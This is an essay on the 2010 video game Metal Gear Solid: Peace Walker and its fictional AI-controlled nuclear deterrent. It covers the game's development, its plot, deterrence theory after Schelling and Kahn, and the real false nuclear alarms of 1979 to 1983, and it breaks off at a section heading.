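# Metal Gear Solid: Peace Walker and its AI-controlled nuclear deterrent

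## The game, its story so far, and the nuclear ideas it assumes

*Metal Gear Solid: Peace Walker* is a 2010 video game about a nuclear weapon controlled by an artificial intelligence. Kojima Productions developed it for the PlayStation Portable (PSP), Sony's handheld console, and Konami published it. Hideo Kojima, the creator of the Metal Gear series, directed and designed the game and wrote it with Shuyo Murata. The story takes place in Central America in November 1974. A CIA officer has commissioned a walking weapon, Peace Walker, whose AI is to order nuclear retaliation so that no human has to. The final crisis comes from false data and from human officers who believe it, not from the AI going rogue, and the AI stops the crisis by destroying itself.

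Konami released the game in Japan in April 2010 and in North America and Europe that June. An edition with sharper graphics followed in 2011 as part of a PlayStation 3 and Xbox 360 collection, which PlayStation.Blog's *Hideo Kojima Talks Metal Gear Solid HD Collection, Peace Walker HD* (2011) previewed that summer. The same edition came out for current consoles and the PC on 27 August 2026, and Konami's *Relive the Legend, METAL GEAR SOLID* (2026) lists a book of the game's screenplay among the extras. Reviewers liked the game from the start. It averaged 89 out of 100 on Metacritic and received a perfect score from the Japanese magazine Famitsu, and TechRadar's *Metal Gear Solid Master Collection Vol.2 review* called it "still an unsung masterpiece" in 2026. The game had sold 1.99 million copies on the PSP by 2014, but it sold poorly outside Japan, with only about 52,000 disc copies sold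 in its first month in the United States.

### Why Kojima took it over, and for whom he made it

Kojima had not planned to direct the game. He had said that *Metal Gear Solid 4* (2008) would be his last deep involvement in the series, and he meant to give his staff a concept and some guidelines and then make something else. His accounts of why he changed his mind differ a little. In mid-2009 he told the magazine Dengeki PlayStation that a story about nuclear deterrence and the Cold War would probably be "very confusing to young people, because of generational differences". Kotaku and The Escapist's *How Kojima Got Pulled Back Into Metal Gear* reported the remark in English translation, and The Escapist took "young people" to mean the players.

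They may well have been his own employees. Kojima gave the same reason at the Tokyo Game Show that September, according to GameSpot's *Kojima talks Peace Walker* (2009). With Costa Rica in 1974 as the setting and nuclear deterrence as the theme, he said, "the younger developers were having trouble". In a Konami question-and-answer sheet, included in Pocket Gamer's *Hideo Kojima talks Metal Gear Solid*, he added that it was still a little too early to leave the project entirely to the next generation of creators. MCV's *Kojima returned to MGS work due to ‘dev issues’* has the bluntest version, that there was "a lot of confusion within the team" and the work was not going as he wanted. All of these explanations are probably true. Because its younger staff found the Cold War hard to write about, the studio had good reason to worry about teenage players.

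In 2024 posts that Automaton's *Kojima reveals that Metal Gear Solid* (2024) translated, Kojima recalled lowering the target age to elementary, middle and high school pupils and giving the game the tone of a boys' comic. For the Japanese release, the studio changed a torture scene to torture by tickling to get a milder age rating. The problem, he told Pocket Gamer, was that young people had been born into a world full of armies and nuclear weapons and took it for normal. He hoped they would "ponder and learn about why there are people who advocate" such things. In 2014 he still described the game this way, telling Time that he had tried "to question why countries get nuclear weapons".

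Kojima was writing partly for twelve-year-olds, and he promised GameSpot a "relatively straightforward storyline that's easy to understand". When one of his characters states a theory of deterrence very baldly, the bluntness is at least partly a teaching device, which affects how much weight the game's nuclear argument can bear.

### How it plays

The player controls Snake, or one of his soldiers, on short missions behind enemy lines. The main skill is staying unseen, and the scoring rewards players for knocking guards out and penalizes them for killing many. The player can also recruit an unconscious guard by tying a balloon to him so that an aircraft can collect him. He then goes to work at Mother Base, an abandoned research platform in the Caribbean that is now the headquarters of Snake's private army, Militaires Sans Frontières (MSF). There the player assigns people to combat, research,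 medicine, intelligence or the kitchen, and pays for new weapons from a budget. Kojima described this mixture to the British site CVG, in an interview reported by Game Informer (2010), as "running and maintaining Big Boss' army while handling sneaking missions".

The big battles are against unmanned vehicles, each carrying an AI unit in a pod. Once a vehicle has taken enough damage, the player climbs into the pod and pulls out circuit boards until the machine shuts down. MSF uses these boards and salvaged parts to build Metal Gear ZEKE, a walking weapon meant to deter anyone from attacking the group. The player is therefore assembling one AI deterrent during much of the time spent fighting another.

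### Costa Rica, November 1974

Kojima chose Costa Rica as the setting because its constitution does not allow a regular army. In the game, the Peace Sentinels, a force with the firepower of a land army, have moved into the country, and the government has nothing to send against them. The CIA is paying for the force, which has brought a nuclear warhead. According to GameSpot, Kojima told the Tokyo audience that the opening was "a kind of a Seven Samurai thing", after the Kurosawa film in which defenceless farmers hire swordsmen. He also hinted that President Nixon's resignation, three months before the story begins, would play a part.

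The hired swordsman is Snake, a former American agent who now leads MSF from the coast of Colombia. He dislikes his title, Big Boss. Players of the older games knew Big Boss as a villain, and Kojima told Kotaku that he wanted to tell "how Big Boss began and what changed him". So Snake is the hero of this story but becomes the enemy in a later one, and the game does not treat him as a special authority on war and peace.

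Two visitors bring Snake the job. Ramón Gálvez Mena introduces himself as a professor at the University for Peace, and Paz Ortega Andrade as his student. Snake recognises the professor as a KGB officer and turns him down, but accepts after Paz plays a recording of a voice he knows. Gálvez's real name is Vladimir Zadornov, and he wants Peace Walker for the Soviet Union. Paz instead works for a secret organisation called Cipher, though Snake learns this only after the main crisis.

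Hot Coldman, the CIA's station chief for Central America, is on the other side. He is bald, with a peace symbol on the back of his head. Peace Walker is his project, and two scientists built it for him. Huey Emmerich, an engineer, worked on the machine itself. He was born on the day of the Hiroshima bombing, and his father had worked on the Manhattan Project. Dr. Strangelove, a British specialist in AI, designed the AI that controls it. Kojima took her name from Stanley Kubrick's 1964 comedy, in which an automatic doomsday machine destroys the world.

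Snake follows a shipment to a research site in the mountains, with help from Nicaraguan Sandinista rebels, and hears Coldman announce that he will fire a live nuclear weapon to prove that Peace Walker works. Snake finds Emmerich, who agrees to help stop it. Strangelove is harder to persuade, and she captures and tortures Snake because she believes he can tell her something about the woman whose personality she has put into the machine. He escapes, fails to destroy Peace Walker, and chases it over the border to an American air base on a lake in Nicaragua.

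The series has long used scientists like these two. Konstantin Freybe, who has studied how these games treat history, finds that they often portray weapons engineers as victims of the people they work for. In *How Metal Gear Solid 3: Snake Eater Obscures Moral Ambiguities* (2021), he objects that this leaves little room for the bargain such engineers strike with politicians and soldiers. His criticism applies fairly well to Emmerich, but less easily to Strangelove, who has her own reasons for wanting the machine to exist that have little to do with deterrence.

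### The Boss

The voice on the tape and the personality in the machine belong to The Boss, an American soldier who trained Snake and was close to a mother to him. Her story comes from *Metal Gear Solid 3: Snake Eater* (2004), which takes place ten years earlier. In 1964 the CIA sends Snake into the Soviet Union to bring out a rocket scientist. The Boss intercepts him, announces that she is defecting, and gives a portable nuclear launcher to Volgin, a rogue Soviet colonel, who fires it at a Soviet research site. The Soviet government has tracked an American aircraft in the area and blames the United States. To avoid a war, the United States must prove its innocence by having one of its own agents kill the defector. Snake reluctantly does it. He learns afterwards, from a message left by a Chinese spy, that The Boss had only pretended to defect, under American orders, to get hold of a fortune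 that Volgin controlled. After Volgin used the weapon, she was ordered to let Snake kill her and to die as a traitor without ever explaining, and she obeyed. Strangelove has modelled a machine for nuclear retaliation on someone who gave up her life and reputation to prevent a nuclear war.

### Deterrence, credibility and fail-deadly systems

Kojima used "deterrence" loosely in 2009. He told GameSpot that America and Russia "just kept piling up on their nuclear weapons", then said that any army deters invaders, which he called "yet another theory of deterrence". People in the Cold War thought these theories worked, he said, "and now, we're paying the price". He told Pocket Gamer that even peaceful countries "with no intention of retaliating" keep armies for deterrence. It isn't obvious why a threat that nobody intends to carry out should frighten anyone. The game's plot depends on this puzzle,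 and stating it requires a few more exact terms.

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit them. It can only work by influencing the attacker's decision beforehand, so it depends on both the size of the threatened damage and the threat's credibility, which is how likely the attacker thinks the other side is to carry it out. In the simplest model, an attacker expects to gain G from a successful attack and to lose C if the victim retaliates, and puts the chance of retaliation at p. The attacker does better to hold back whenever p × C is greater than G.

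Suppose two rival states, North and South, have a hundred missiles each. North attacks first and destroys ninety of South's missiles along with most of its cities. South can still launch a second strike, meaning nuclear retaliation by forces that survived an enemy's first attack, and its ten remaining missiles could destroy ten northern cities. If North counts victory as a gain of 1 and the destruction of ten cities as a loss of 50, it expects to lose more than it gains by attacking whenever it thinks the chance that South will fire is greater than one in fifty. So a threat this large can deter even when it is unlikely to be carried out, at least against an enemy who calculates this way.

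North still has reason to doubt that South would retaliate. Once South's cities are gone, firing the ten missiles would kill millions of people in North and bring nobody back. A southern leader who had sincerely promised to retaliate might then decide not to, and North can work that out in advance.

If both states have a second strike big enough to destroy the other as a functioning society, neither can expect to survive a war that it starts. This is called mutually assured destruction, and by 1974 it was the usual description of the relationship between the United States and the Soviet Union. Despite the name, the destruction is not assured, because surviving missiles only give each side the ability to destroy the other, and whoever gives the order must still decide whether to use them.

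One way to close that gap is to decide on retaliation beforehand. Engineers usually want dangerous equipment to be fail-safe, so a train's brakes clamp on when its air line breaks. A fail-deadly system is instead designed so that an attack or the loss of command leads to retaliation. South could tell its missile crews to fire if the capital goes silent for a day, and North would then gain nothing by killing South's leaders in the first minutes of a war. The threat becomes more credible because fewer people are left who could change their minds. But a capital can go silent for other reasons, and a system that retaliates without confirmation will also act on a false warning of an incoming attack. South's crews could at least hesitate, whereas Coldman's weapon is a fail-deadly system with no crew.

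## The machine and the argument for taking humans out of retaliation

Peace Walker weighs 500 tons, and a boy who has seen it in the jungle says it is about 80 feet tall. It mostly walks on four legs but can rear up on two, and Emmerich estimates its top speed on level ground at 25 miles an hour. He gave it legs because Coldman wants to keep several of these machines in the mountains and forests of Central America, where wheels would be little use. Much of this information comes from optional taped conversations, and fans have transcribed some of them on Metal Gear Wiki.

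Peace Walker has to survive an enemy's first attack, so its builders made it hard to find. Shielding hides it from radar and satellites, and it can walk away from the spot where an enemy last saw it. The game compares it to a ballistic-missile submarine, which slightly weakens Coldman's case for building it. By 1967 the US Navy had forty-one such submarines that could already deliver a second strike from hiding, so Peace Walker differs mainly in having no crew.

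Peace Walker carries a nuclear missile and a hydrogen bomb more powerful than the Tsar Bomba, the largest weapon ever tested. No missile or bomber could lift this bomb, so Peace Walker would carry it into enemy territory on foot and blow itself up. Coldman hopes to line the Caribbean coast with these machines, which would put all of North America, South America and the West Indies within range. That range doesn't suit a weapon meant to frighten Moscow, which is across an ocean and more than 10,000 kilometres from Nicaragua.

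### Two pods, one rule and a link to NORAD

The machine's AI sits in two pods. Emmerich built the Reptile Pod, which mainly runs the body and imitates the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement. Strangelove built the Mammal Pod, which makes the decisions about retaliation and imitates the cerebrum, the part that does most of the thinking. "Without his Reptile Pod, my Mammal Pod wouldn't function," Strangelove tells Snake, in dialogue quoted on Metal Gear Wiki.

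Three earlier weapons, the Pupa, the Chrysalis and the Cocoon, were prototypes. According to Metal Gear Wiki, they can speak only pre-set phrases, whereas Peace Walker composes its own. The names follow the development of a butterfly, and Strangelove calls the Mammal Pod BS-Imago, which combines an abbreviation of "Boss" with the word for an adult insect.

According to Metal Gear Wiki, Peace Walker's Mammal Pod is designed to launch only in response to a nuclear attack, and it then selects the best target from a list that people drew up beforehand. But the pod detects an attack only through the data it receives, so in practice it launches whenever the data indicate one. Anyone who controls the data can therefore make it strike first and steer it towards a particular target on the list.

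The data come from the warning network of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for incoming missiles and bombers. NORAD's officers rely on radar stations and satellites that detect the heat of a launch. Coldman's project has covert channels into this network, because a machine that acts without people needs the information they would have used. Peace Walker can also send data to NORAD, over a signal spread across so many frequencies that it is very hard to jam. The officers and the machine might have served as a check on each other, but this link allows the same false data to deceive both.

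The machine's own designer cannot call it off either. Only Coldman knows the abort code, according to Fandom's *The Boss AI*, and the Mammal Pod's shell can withstand anything short of a nuclear bomb. These features make sense in a fail-deadly system, since an attacker who could switch it off would have less to fear. But they also mean that only Coldman can easily correct a mistake.

### Why the Mammal Pod imitates The Boss

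Strangelove's official reason for choosing The Boss is that The Boss had the finest rational mind available. Strangelove argues that a copy of that mind could pick the most suitable targets for retaliation, however painful the choice. In return for her work, she demanded everything the CIA held on The Boss, including her personal history, service records, medical data, letters, and files on every operation The Boss took part in, every decision she made and even every emotion she felt.

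Her private reason matters more to her. She met The Boss in 1961, when both worked on Project Mercury, the first American programme to send people into space. (The Boss's part in it is the game's invention.) Strangelove fell in love with her and has never believed that she was a traitor. She cares little for Coldman's goals, and hopes that a good enough copy of The Boss will tell her what really happened in 1964.

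The files don't show whether The Boss truly defected, and Strangelove cannot finish the pod without knowing, so she tortures Snake to find out. He refuses to talk, and she takes his silence as her answer. In a retrospective on the fan site I Choose to Stand, the reviewer finds this hard to believe, since Strangelove already had a view about The Boss's innocence and could have programmed it in to see whether the AI worked. The reviewer adds that the game never explains how the AI came to work at all.

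The complaint is fair as engineering, but the missing fact matters for a machine that controls nuclear retaliation. The Boss died because her government ordered her to, and her death also prevented a nuclear war. Her record would fit equally well a soldier who carries out any order and a woman who would give up anything to stop such a war. Coldman needs the obedient soldier. Strangelove runs simulations to test the pod's decisions, but a simulated launch order might not reveal which of the two she has copied.

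### Coldman's argument

Coldman planned the mission on which Snake killed The Boss. The CIA later moved him from a director's post to Central America, and he wants the old job back. He explains his theory to Emmerich early in the game and to the captured Snake later on. As a series of steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Nuclear deterrence works only if an attacker is certain that the victim will retaliate.
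2. Human leaders cannot offer that certainty, because people hesitate to destroy their own kind.
3. A machine does not hesitate.
4. So a machine that controls retaliation is a perfect deterrent, and no human being can be one.

Coldman then adds a claim about proof. Opponents will believe in the machine only after they have seen it launch a live nuclear weapon.

Kojima did not write Coldman as a simple fool. According to Metal Gear Wiki, while the game was still in development, Kojima used one of Coldman's lines, about having to meet peace halfway, in a blog post supporting President Obama's 2009 Prague speech about a world without nuclear weapons. The wiki also notes that the tattoo on the back of Coldman's head includes the Latin for "man is a wolf to man". This fits poorly with his second premise, since a person who believed that would presumably expect human beings to retaliate readily.

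As evidence that humans hesitate, he cites a Soviet submarine commander who refused to fire on an American destroyer during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. He evidently means Vasily Arkhipov, although Arkhipov was a senior staff officer on board and Valentin Savitsky commanded the boat, B-59. American ships had found it near Cuba and were dropping depth charges around it. Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach Moscow, ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, according to National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016). In the best-known account, Arkhipov talked him out of it. According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), outsiders learned about the officers' decision only after the Cold War, so a CIA officer could not have cited it in 1974.

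The anachronism is harmless, but the example does not support Coldman's argument. One officer refused to fire and another had been ready to, so it is weak evidence that humans in general hold back. It also doesn't show a country failing to retaliate, because no war had started, though the men on B-59 did not know whether one had. Arkhipov's hesitation prevented a nuclear launch in response to an attack that his colleagues feared but that had not happened. If Coldman's machine had been aboard with the same bad information, it would have had no similar hesitation to stop it from launching.

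### What a live launch would prove

Emmerich joined the project because Coldman told him that their work would end the use of nuclear weapons. He is appalled to learn about the live launch and suggests firing the missile without a warhead. Coldman answers that a dummy would be pointless. In the games site Giant Bomb's summary of his view, the Soviets have to see that Peace Walker would destroy them where a normal human would back down. Emmerich suspects that Coldman really wants a live launch to give him "a leg up in negotiations with Langley", meaning CIA headquarters.

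Emmerich is probably right about the motive, and his technical point is stronger than he makes it sound. By 1974 nobody doubted that American missiles could fly or that American warheads could explode. The new and doubtful claim was that no human could stop the retaliation. A launch could not prove this, because an observer in Moscow would see a missile leave an American base but could not tell whether a computer or a human had ordered it.

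The test also defeats its own purpose. Peace Walker can only retaliate, and nobody has attacked the United States, so Coldman has to feed it false data about a Soviet attack before it will fire. Unless the Soviets discover this, they will conclude that the Americans have started using nuclear weapons without provocation. If they do discover it, they will learn that false data can make Peace Walker fire on a country that has not attacked. Neither conclusion would convince them that leaving the United States alone is the safe choice, which a deterrent must do as well as frighten them.

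### Schelling, Kahn and the secret machine

Coldman's theory has a respectable precedent in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain power over an opponent by giving up their own freedom to choose. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy who knows this has to take its threat to fight more seriously. Handing retaliation to a machine is the same kind of commitment.

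But the commitments Schelling described work only if the opponent knows about them. He also did not think a threat had to be certain, and in the same book he described threats that leave something to chance. A state that cannot convincingly promise to start a nuclear war may still be able to create a real risk of one, and a large enough risk can deter. So Coldman's first premise could be false even if his second is true.

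In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation called the Doomsday Machine. A computer would be connected to sensors across the United States and to a device that could destroy all human life. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device. Kahn granted that the machine would be frightening, hard to evade and perhaps even cheap. But he rejected it, even assuming it would seldom go wrong, because nobody could control it and a failure would kill too many people too automatically.

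Stanley Kubrick read Kahn and consulted Schelling before he made *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that nobody can switch off, but its leaders have put off announcing it until the following Monday. An American general, unaware of the machine, sends his bombers to attack. Dr. Strangelove, a presidential adviser, points out that the machine is useless as a deterrent if its owners keep it secret. The critic Roth, in *SNAAAAAAAKE! Part 7*, calls Peace Walker "basically a sexier version" of this device. Peace Walker has the same defect, because it is a covert project in a foreign jungle. The one Soviet officer who certainly knows about it, Zadornov, helped to build it and wants to steal it.

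With his demonstration, Coldman tries to solve the film's problem. Some kind of announcement would be necessary, but states have less destructive ways to make one. They can publish a policy, invite observers, hold an exercise or let the other side's spies see the right documents.

### How much certainty is worth

The earlier test for deterrence reduces to qH > G, where q is the chance of retaliation as the attacker sees it, H is the harm it would do and G is the attacker's gain. If G is 10 and H is 100, any q above 0.1 is enough to deter. At q = 0.5 the attacker already expects to lose 50 in order to gain 10, so making retaliation certain adds very little deterrence in this case.

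Making retaliation certain also raises the risk of a mistaken launch. The following numbers are invented, and only the comparison between them matters. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of a false warning that looks like a real attack, and that human officers recognise 90% of these as false in time. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is then 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. Over 40 years, the risk of at least one is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%. With a machine that acts on every convincing warning, the yearly risk is 5%.

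| Share of false warnings stopped | Yearly risk of mistaken launch | Risk over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (humans) | 0.5% | about 18% |
| 50% (a more careful machine) | 2.5% | about 64% |
| 0% (a machine that trusts its data) | 5% | about 87% |

In reality, convincing false warnings may be much rarer than this, or officers may be worse at spotting them. If the chance of one were one in a thousand each year, the 40-year risk would fall to about 0.4% with humans and 4% with a machine that accepts every warning, which is still about a tenfold difference.

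For the trade to be worthwhile, Coldman would have to believe that a deliberate attack was very likely under human control. With the original numbers, his machine adds 4.5 percentage points of risk every year. Suppose that it prevented every deliberate attack, and that a mistaken launch and a deliberate attack are equally bad. The machine would then reduce the total danger only if the chance of a deliberate attack under human control were above 4.5% a year, or about 84% over 40 years. Some people in the 1950s were that pessimistic, but it is a lot to assume.

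The middle row of the table leaves room for a machine that is harder to fool, one that compares sensors and waits when they disagree. But retaliation would then no longer be certain, and certainty was Coldman's whole reason for building the machine. The more cautious machine would sometimes wait during a real attack, and an enemy could try to make its attack look like a malfunction.

Coldman has a good reply, which is that q is the attacker's estimate and may be far lower than 0.5. Soviet planners might have doubted that an American president would take pointless revenge, or hoped that their first few missiles would kill everyone entitled to order it. If they put q at 0.05, then qH is only 5 and the attack looks worthwhile. G can also rise in a crisis, when a government that expects to be hit anyway may see a great advantage in hitting first. With G at 60, only a q above 0.6 would deter it.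 Under those conditions, a machine that no one can frighten or assassinate would make a real difference, provided the enemy knew about it.

This is a serious argument for ensuring that somebody can retaliate after the leaders are dead, but a weaker one for taking the decision away from humans. A government can give authority in advance to officers who are likely to survive, including submarine crews, and the Soviet Union later built its Perimeter system to address the same worry. Hesitant officers would still leave q below 1, but q would only have to exceed the threshold.

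A government that insisted on a machine would still not need Coldman's version. Kahn's imaginary computer waited for bombs to explode, which is much harder to fake than a set of radar tracks. Peace Walker could also wait, because it is hidden, mobile and armoured against nuclear war. Instead, it responds to data about missiles that are supposedly still in the air. Coldman's theory gives no reason for the hurry, since an enemy certain of destruction tomorrow would have nearly as much reason to hold back as one certain of it in half an hour.

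## The launch crisis: false data, a human decision to retaliate, and an AI that stops it

On 23 November 1974, Peace Walker is at the American base in Nicaragua. Coldman has timed his test for when the American president is away in Vladivostok for arms talks with the Soviets. The talks were a real event, at which Gerald Ford met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that weekend. The fullest account of what follows is Metal Gear Wiki's *Peace Walker Incident*.

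### One fake attack, two targets

By the time Snake reaches the control tower, Strangelove has followed Coldman's orders and entered false data showing a Soviet nuclear attack on the United States, using a terminal in a van with a satellite dish on its roof. This gives Peace Walker an attack to retaliate against. The Mammal Pod is supposed to choose the target, but Coldman has designed the fake attack so that the pod will choose Mother Base, MSF's platform in the Caribbean. Destroying it would rid him of Snake's army. He also expects the trade winds to spread fallout across the region and ruin its crops and fisheries, leaving many people available to build more Peace Walkers.

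This makes little sense as a warning to Moscow. A Soviet planner would learn that the American machine responds to a Soviet attack on the United States by bombing a group of mercenaries. It also makes Strangelove's work on the pod's judgement nearly irrelevant, since Coldman's input has already set the target.

Zadornov now turns on Coldman, his secret partner, whom he has been supplying with Soviet technology in return for land. His troops have taken over the base, and he wants the missile to hit Cuba. Once the world sees a missile from an American base destroy a Soviet ally, he expects Central America to turn against the United States. He also plans to kill Snake and blame the CIA, which would give the Sandinistas a martyr like Che Guevara.

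He puts a gun in Paz's hands and tells her to shoot Coldman. When she can't, he grips her hands and fires the gun himself, taking care not to kill Coldman, whose launch code he still needs. He forces Coldman to put a disk into the briefcase handcuffed to his arm, and threatens to crush Strangelove's "beloved", presumably the pod, unless she changes the target.

The briefcase and the code are meant to restrict launches to authorised people, but a man with a gun can get both. MSF and the Sandinistas storm the tower before Zadornov can kill Snake, and they take Zadornov and Coldman prisoner. But they don't remove the briefcase from Coldman's arm or change the target from Cuba.

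### The dying man's code

Evidence from the game suggests that Coldman activates Peace Walker before Snake's final battle with it, although some plot summaries reverse the order. According to Metal Gear Wiki's *Peace Walker*, the countdown to the Cuba launch runs during that battle. In Fandom's transcript of the dialogue, Coldman is still alive when Snake demands an end to the transmission, but Strangelove speaks of him in the past tense when she urges Snake to stop the pod. The confusion may come from an earlier fight with the same machine in Costa Rica.

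Coldman is bleeding to death aboard an MSF helicopter when he enters the activation code, before Snake's deputy, Kazuhira Miller, can stop him. He then reveals that the false data going to Peace Walker is also going to NORAD, so his test compares how a machine and human officers respond to the same fake attack. He predicts that the officers will believe the attack is real but still be unable to strike back, while Peace Walker will fire.

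Miller demands the abort code, and Coldman refuses. He sounds less certain by the end, saying that he can "only pray" his theory is right and that he will be dead anyway if Washington retaliates. Nobody else knows the code, so his death removes the only way to call the machine off.

Snake attacks Peace Walker and destroys its ability to launch. If the player is too slow, the missile launches and the game ends. Even if the player wins, the transmission to NORAD continues, because the equipment that controls it is inside the armoured Mammal Pod. Emmerich suggests sinking Peace Walker in the nearby lake, where water might ruin the electronics, but Miller points out that it weighs 500 tons and nobody can lift it.

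### Washington decides to retaliate

NORAD's officers believe the data. They move to DEFCON 3, the middle level of the American alert scale, on which 1 means nuclear war is imminent or under way. Emmerich, who has broken into the transmission, tells Snake that radar stations are tracking the missiles and that the warning satellites' status is green. A NORAD operator then reports 1,500 missiles crossing the North Pole towards the West Coast and calls for DEFCON 2 and preparations to launch.

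In the capital, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, is meeting with members of Congress and a representative of the defense secretary. They cannot reach the president. In the game, the launch decision passes to Congress, specifically to the Speaker of the House, although a real president keeps that authority abroad and travels with the means to use it. After a frantic argument, the group agrees to retaliate.

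The group should have found the reported attack puzzling. In 1974, 1,500 missiles was nearly the entire Soviet land-based force, and firing them all at the West Coast would have left the American missile fields in Montana and on the Great Plains untouched. The Soviets would also have been attacking while their leader was hosting the American president, although a suspicious officer might have considered that an ideal time to attack. The group also had no need to hurry, since American submarines could have retaliated the next day.

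The officers did have one good reason to believe the warning. Radars and satellites detect missiles in different ways and usually fail for different reasons, so a mistake is unlikely when both show an attack. Here, though, both reports came from one set of false data, so their agreement was no stronger evidence than a single report. The officers would have needed a source that Peace Walker could not reach to discover this.

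Snake becomes that source when Emmerich connects him to the Pentagon. "The radar blips you're seeing are all fakes," he tells the Chairman, in dialogue quoted in Metal Gear Wiki's *Hot Coldman*. The Chairman replies that if Snake is lying, they have ten minutes to live, and that more Americans will die unless they retaliate. His second point is weak, because retaliation would not stop missiles already in flight, and the Soviets would have few others left on land to destroy. The Chairman asks to speak to the station chief who planned the experiment, and Snake tells him the man is dead.

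Snake finally wins over the Chairman by describing a secret meeting with President Johnson that the Chairman attended after the 1964 mission. This confirms Snake's identity but provides no evidence about the missiles, so the Chairman reaches the right conclusion by trusting a man who left American service and now runs a private army. When the Chairman tries to cancel the strike, another officer pulls a gun on him.

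### Into the lake

While the Chairman is held at gunpoint, the Mammal Pod opens by itself. Snake climbs in and pulls out its memory boards, but the transmission continues because the Reptile Pod has taken over. In Washington, the armed officer claims the authority to order the strike and does so, calling deterrence a fool's dream.

Snake shoots at the machine in desperation. It seems to malfunction, then stands upright and begins to sing "Sing", a 1973 hit by the Carpenters, in The Boss's voice. It walks into the lake, and the water shorts out its circuits. On NORAD's screens, peace symbols replace the missiles.

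Strangelove believes that The Boss is drowning herself to stop the data. According to Metal Gear Wiki's *Dr. Strangelove*, the sacrifice convinces her that The Boss never betrayed her country. There is a good case that the AI is acting on The Boss's values. Nobody ordered the pod to open, a short circuit would not easily explain the peace symbols, and The Boss had already given her life once to prevent a nuclear war.

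However, the act proves almost nothing about 1964. Strangelove finished the pod only after taking Snake's silence under torture as evidence of The Boss's loyalty. If she built that belief into the pod, its selflessness may reflect her belief.

After an injury, healthy parts of a human brain can sometimes take over the work of damaged ones, and Emmerich thinks the Reptile Pod has done the same for the Mammal Pod. This would explain how any part of The Boss could survive the loss of the memory boards, but not why the machine walks into the lake. For that, Emmerich can only suggest that the machine is using its heart.

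The AI could also have walked into the lake by accident because it was damaged. Snake had just removed much of its memory and was still firing at its body. In the earlier fight, damage made it behave erratically until Coldman's helicopter fired a few rounds at the pod, which apparently fixed the fault. The song may not have been a spontaneous choice, since versions of it play inside the other AI pods when the player climbs in, according to Fandom. The peace symbols could be Coldman's, as he has one tattooed on his head.

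The staging clearly favours Strangelove's view, and the characters accept it. Snake is bitter because he feels The Boss betrayed her life as a soldier by laying down her gun, and he finally takes the title Big Boss. But the battle limits any comforting interpretation. If the player loses, Peace Walker fires on Cuba, so whatever made it end the transmission did not make it refuse to launch.

The machine is therefore "rogue" only in that it finally abandons the task its makers gave it. Until then, it does what they built it to do with the data it receives. People cause the danger by exceeding their authority: Coldman with his private test, Zadornov with his hijacking, and the officer with the gun. Later in the series' story, Cipher responds to the incident by binding its own AIs with strict rules, which is odd because an AI's one unplanned act ended the crisis.

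Coldman is wrong about both humans and machines. He thought that humans would be unable to retaliate, but they choose to within minutes, and the Chairman backs down only because he stops believing the attack is real. Coldman also thought that a machine would be the perfect deterrent because it would retaliate without fail, but his machine destroys itself while the false attack is still under way. Snake had badly damaged it by then, but a weapon meant to work during a nuclear war should be built to withstand damage.

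### Two real false alarms

The closest real parallel came five years after the events of the game. On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live warning screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow entered the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard.

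In 1979, officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no launches, and the alert ended after about six minutes. The false data had entered the system after the sensors, so officers could still check it against the sensor readings. In the game, the sensor displays appear to confirm the attack.

In his memoirs, Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA, gave a more frightening version. He wrote that a call at 3 a.m. woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with news of some 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation before calling the president. A second call raised the number to 2,200. A minute before he meant to wake Carter, Brzezinski learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates tied this to the November alarm, but other accounts place that alarm later in the morning, so he may have confused it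 with one of the false alarms of June 1980.

The June alarms came from a computer that put 2s in place of 0s in messages about the number of missiles launched. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors again detected no missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that there would be more false alerts and that "human safeguards" would contain them. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan found this too optimistic. During a serious crisis, or if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time, the same alarms might have led officers to launch the bombers, or worse.

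Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, faced his alarm at a much worse moment. He was on duty in a bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner. Shortly after midnight, his screens showed one American missile launch, then four more, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches.

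Within minutes he reported a malfunction to his superiors, who would have had to decide whether to retaliate. He later said he had been about fifty-fifty on whether the alarm was false, and recalled that some 23 minutes passed before he knew he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the satellites' false alarm.

| | The game, 1974 | NORAD, 1979 | Petrov, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
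| On the screens | 1,500 missiles | A large Soviet attack | One missile, then four more |
| Checks | Radar and satellite displays affected by the same false data | Radars and satellites, which showed no launches | Size of the attack, ground radar, doubts about a new system |
| Time | About ten minutes left when Snake calls | About six minutes | Minutes to report, about 23 to be sure |
| Response | Order to retaliate | Alert cancelled | Report of a malfunction |

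People often cite Petrov as proof that a human should stay in charge of the decision, and his case is good evidence for it. But he doubted the alarm mainly because it showed too few missiles for a real attack. That reasoning would have failed with Coldman's data, which showed 1,500 missiles, about as many as a real attack would involve. Petrov was lucky that his false alarm was implausible. The officers in 1979 did see a plausible attack, and a second source of information showed them it was false.

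### Metal Gear ZEKE

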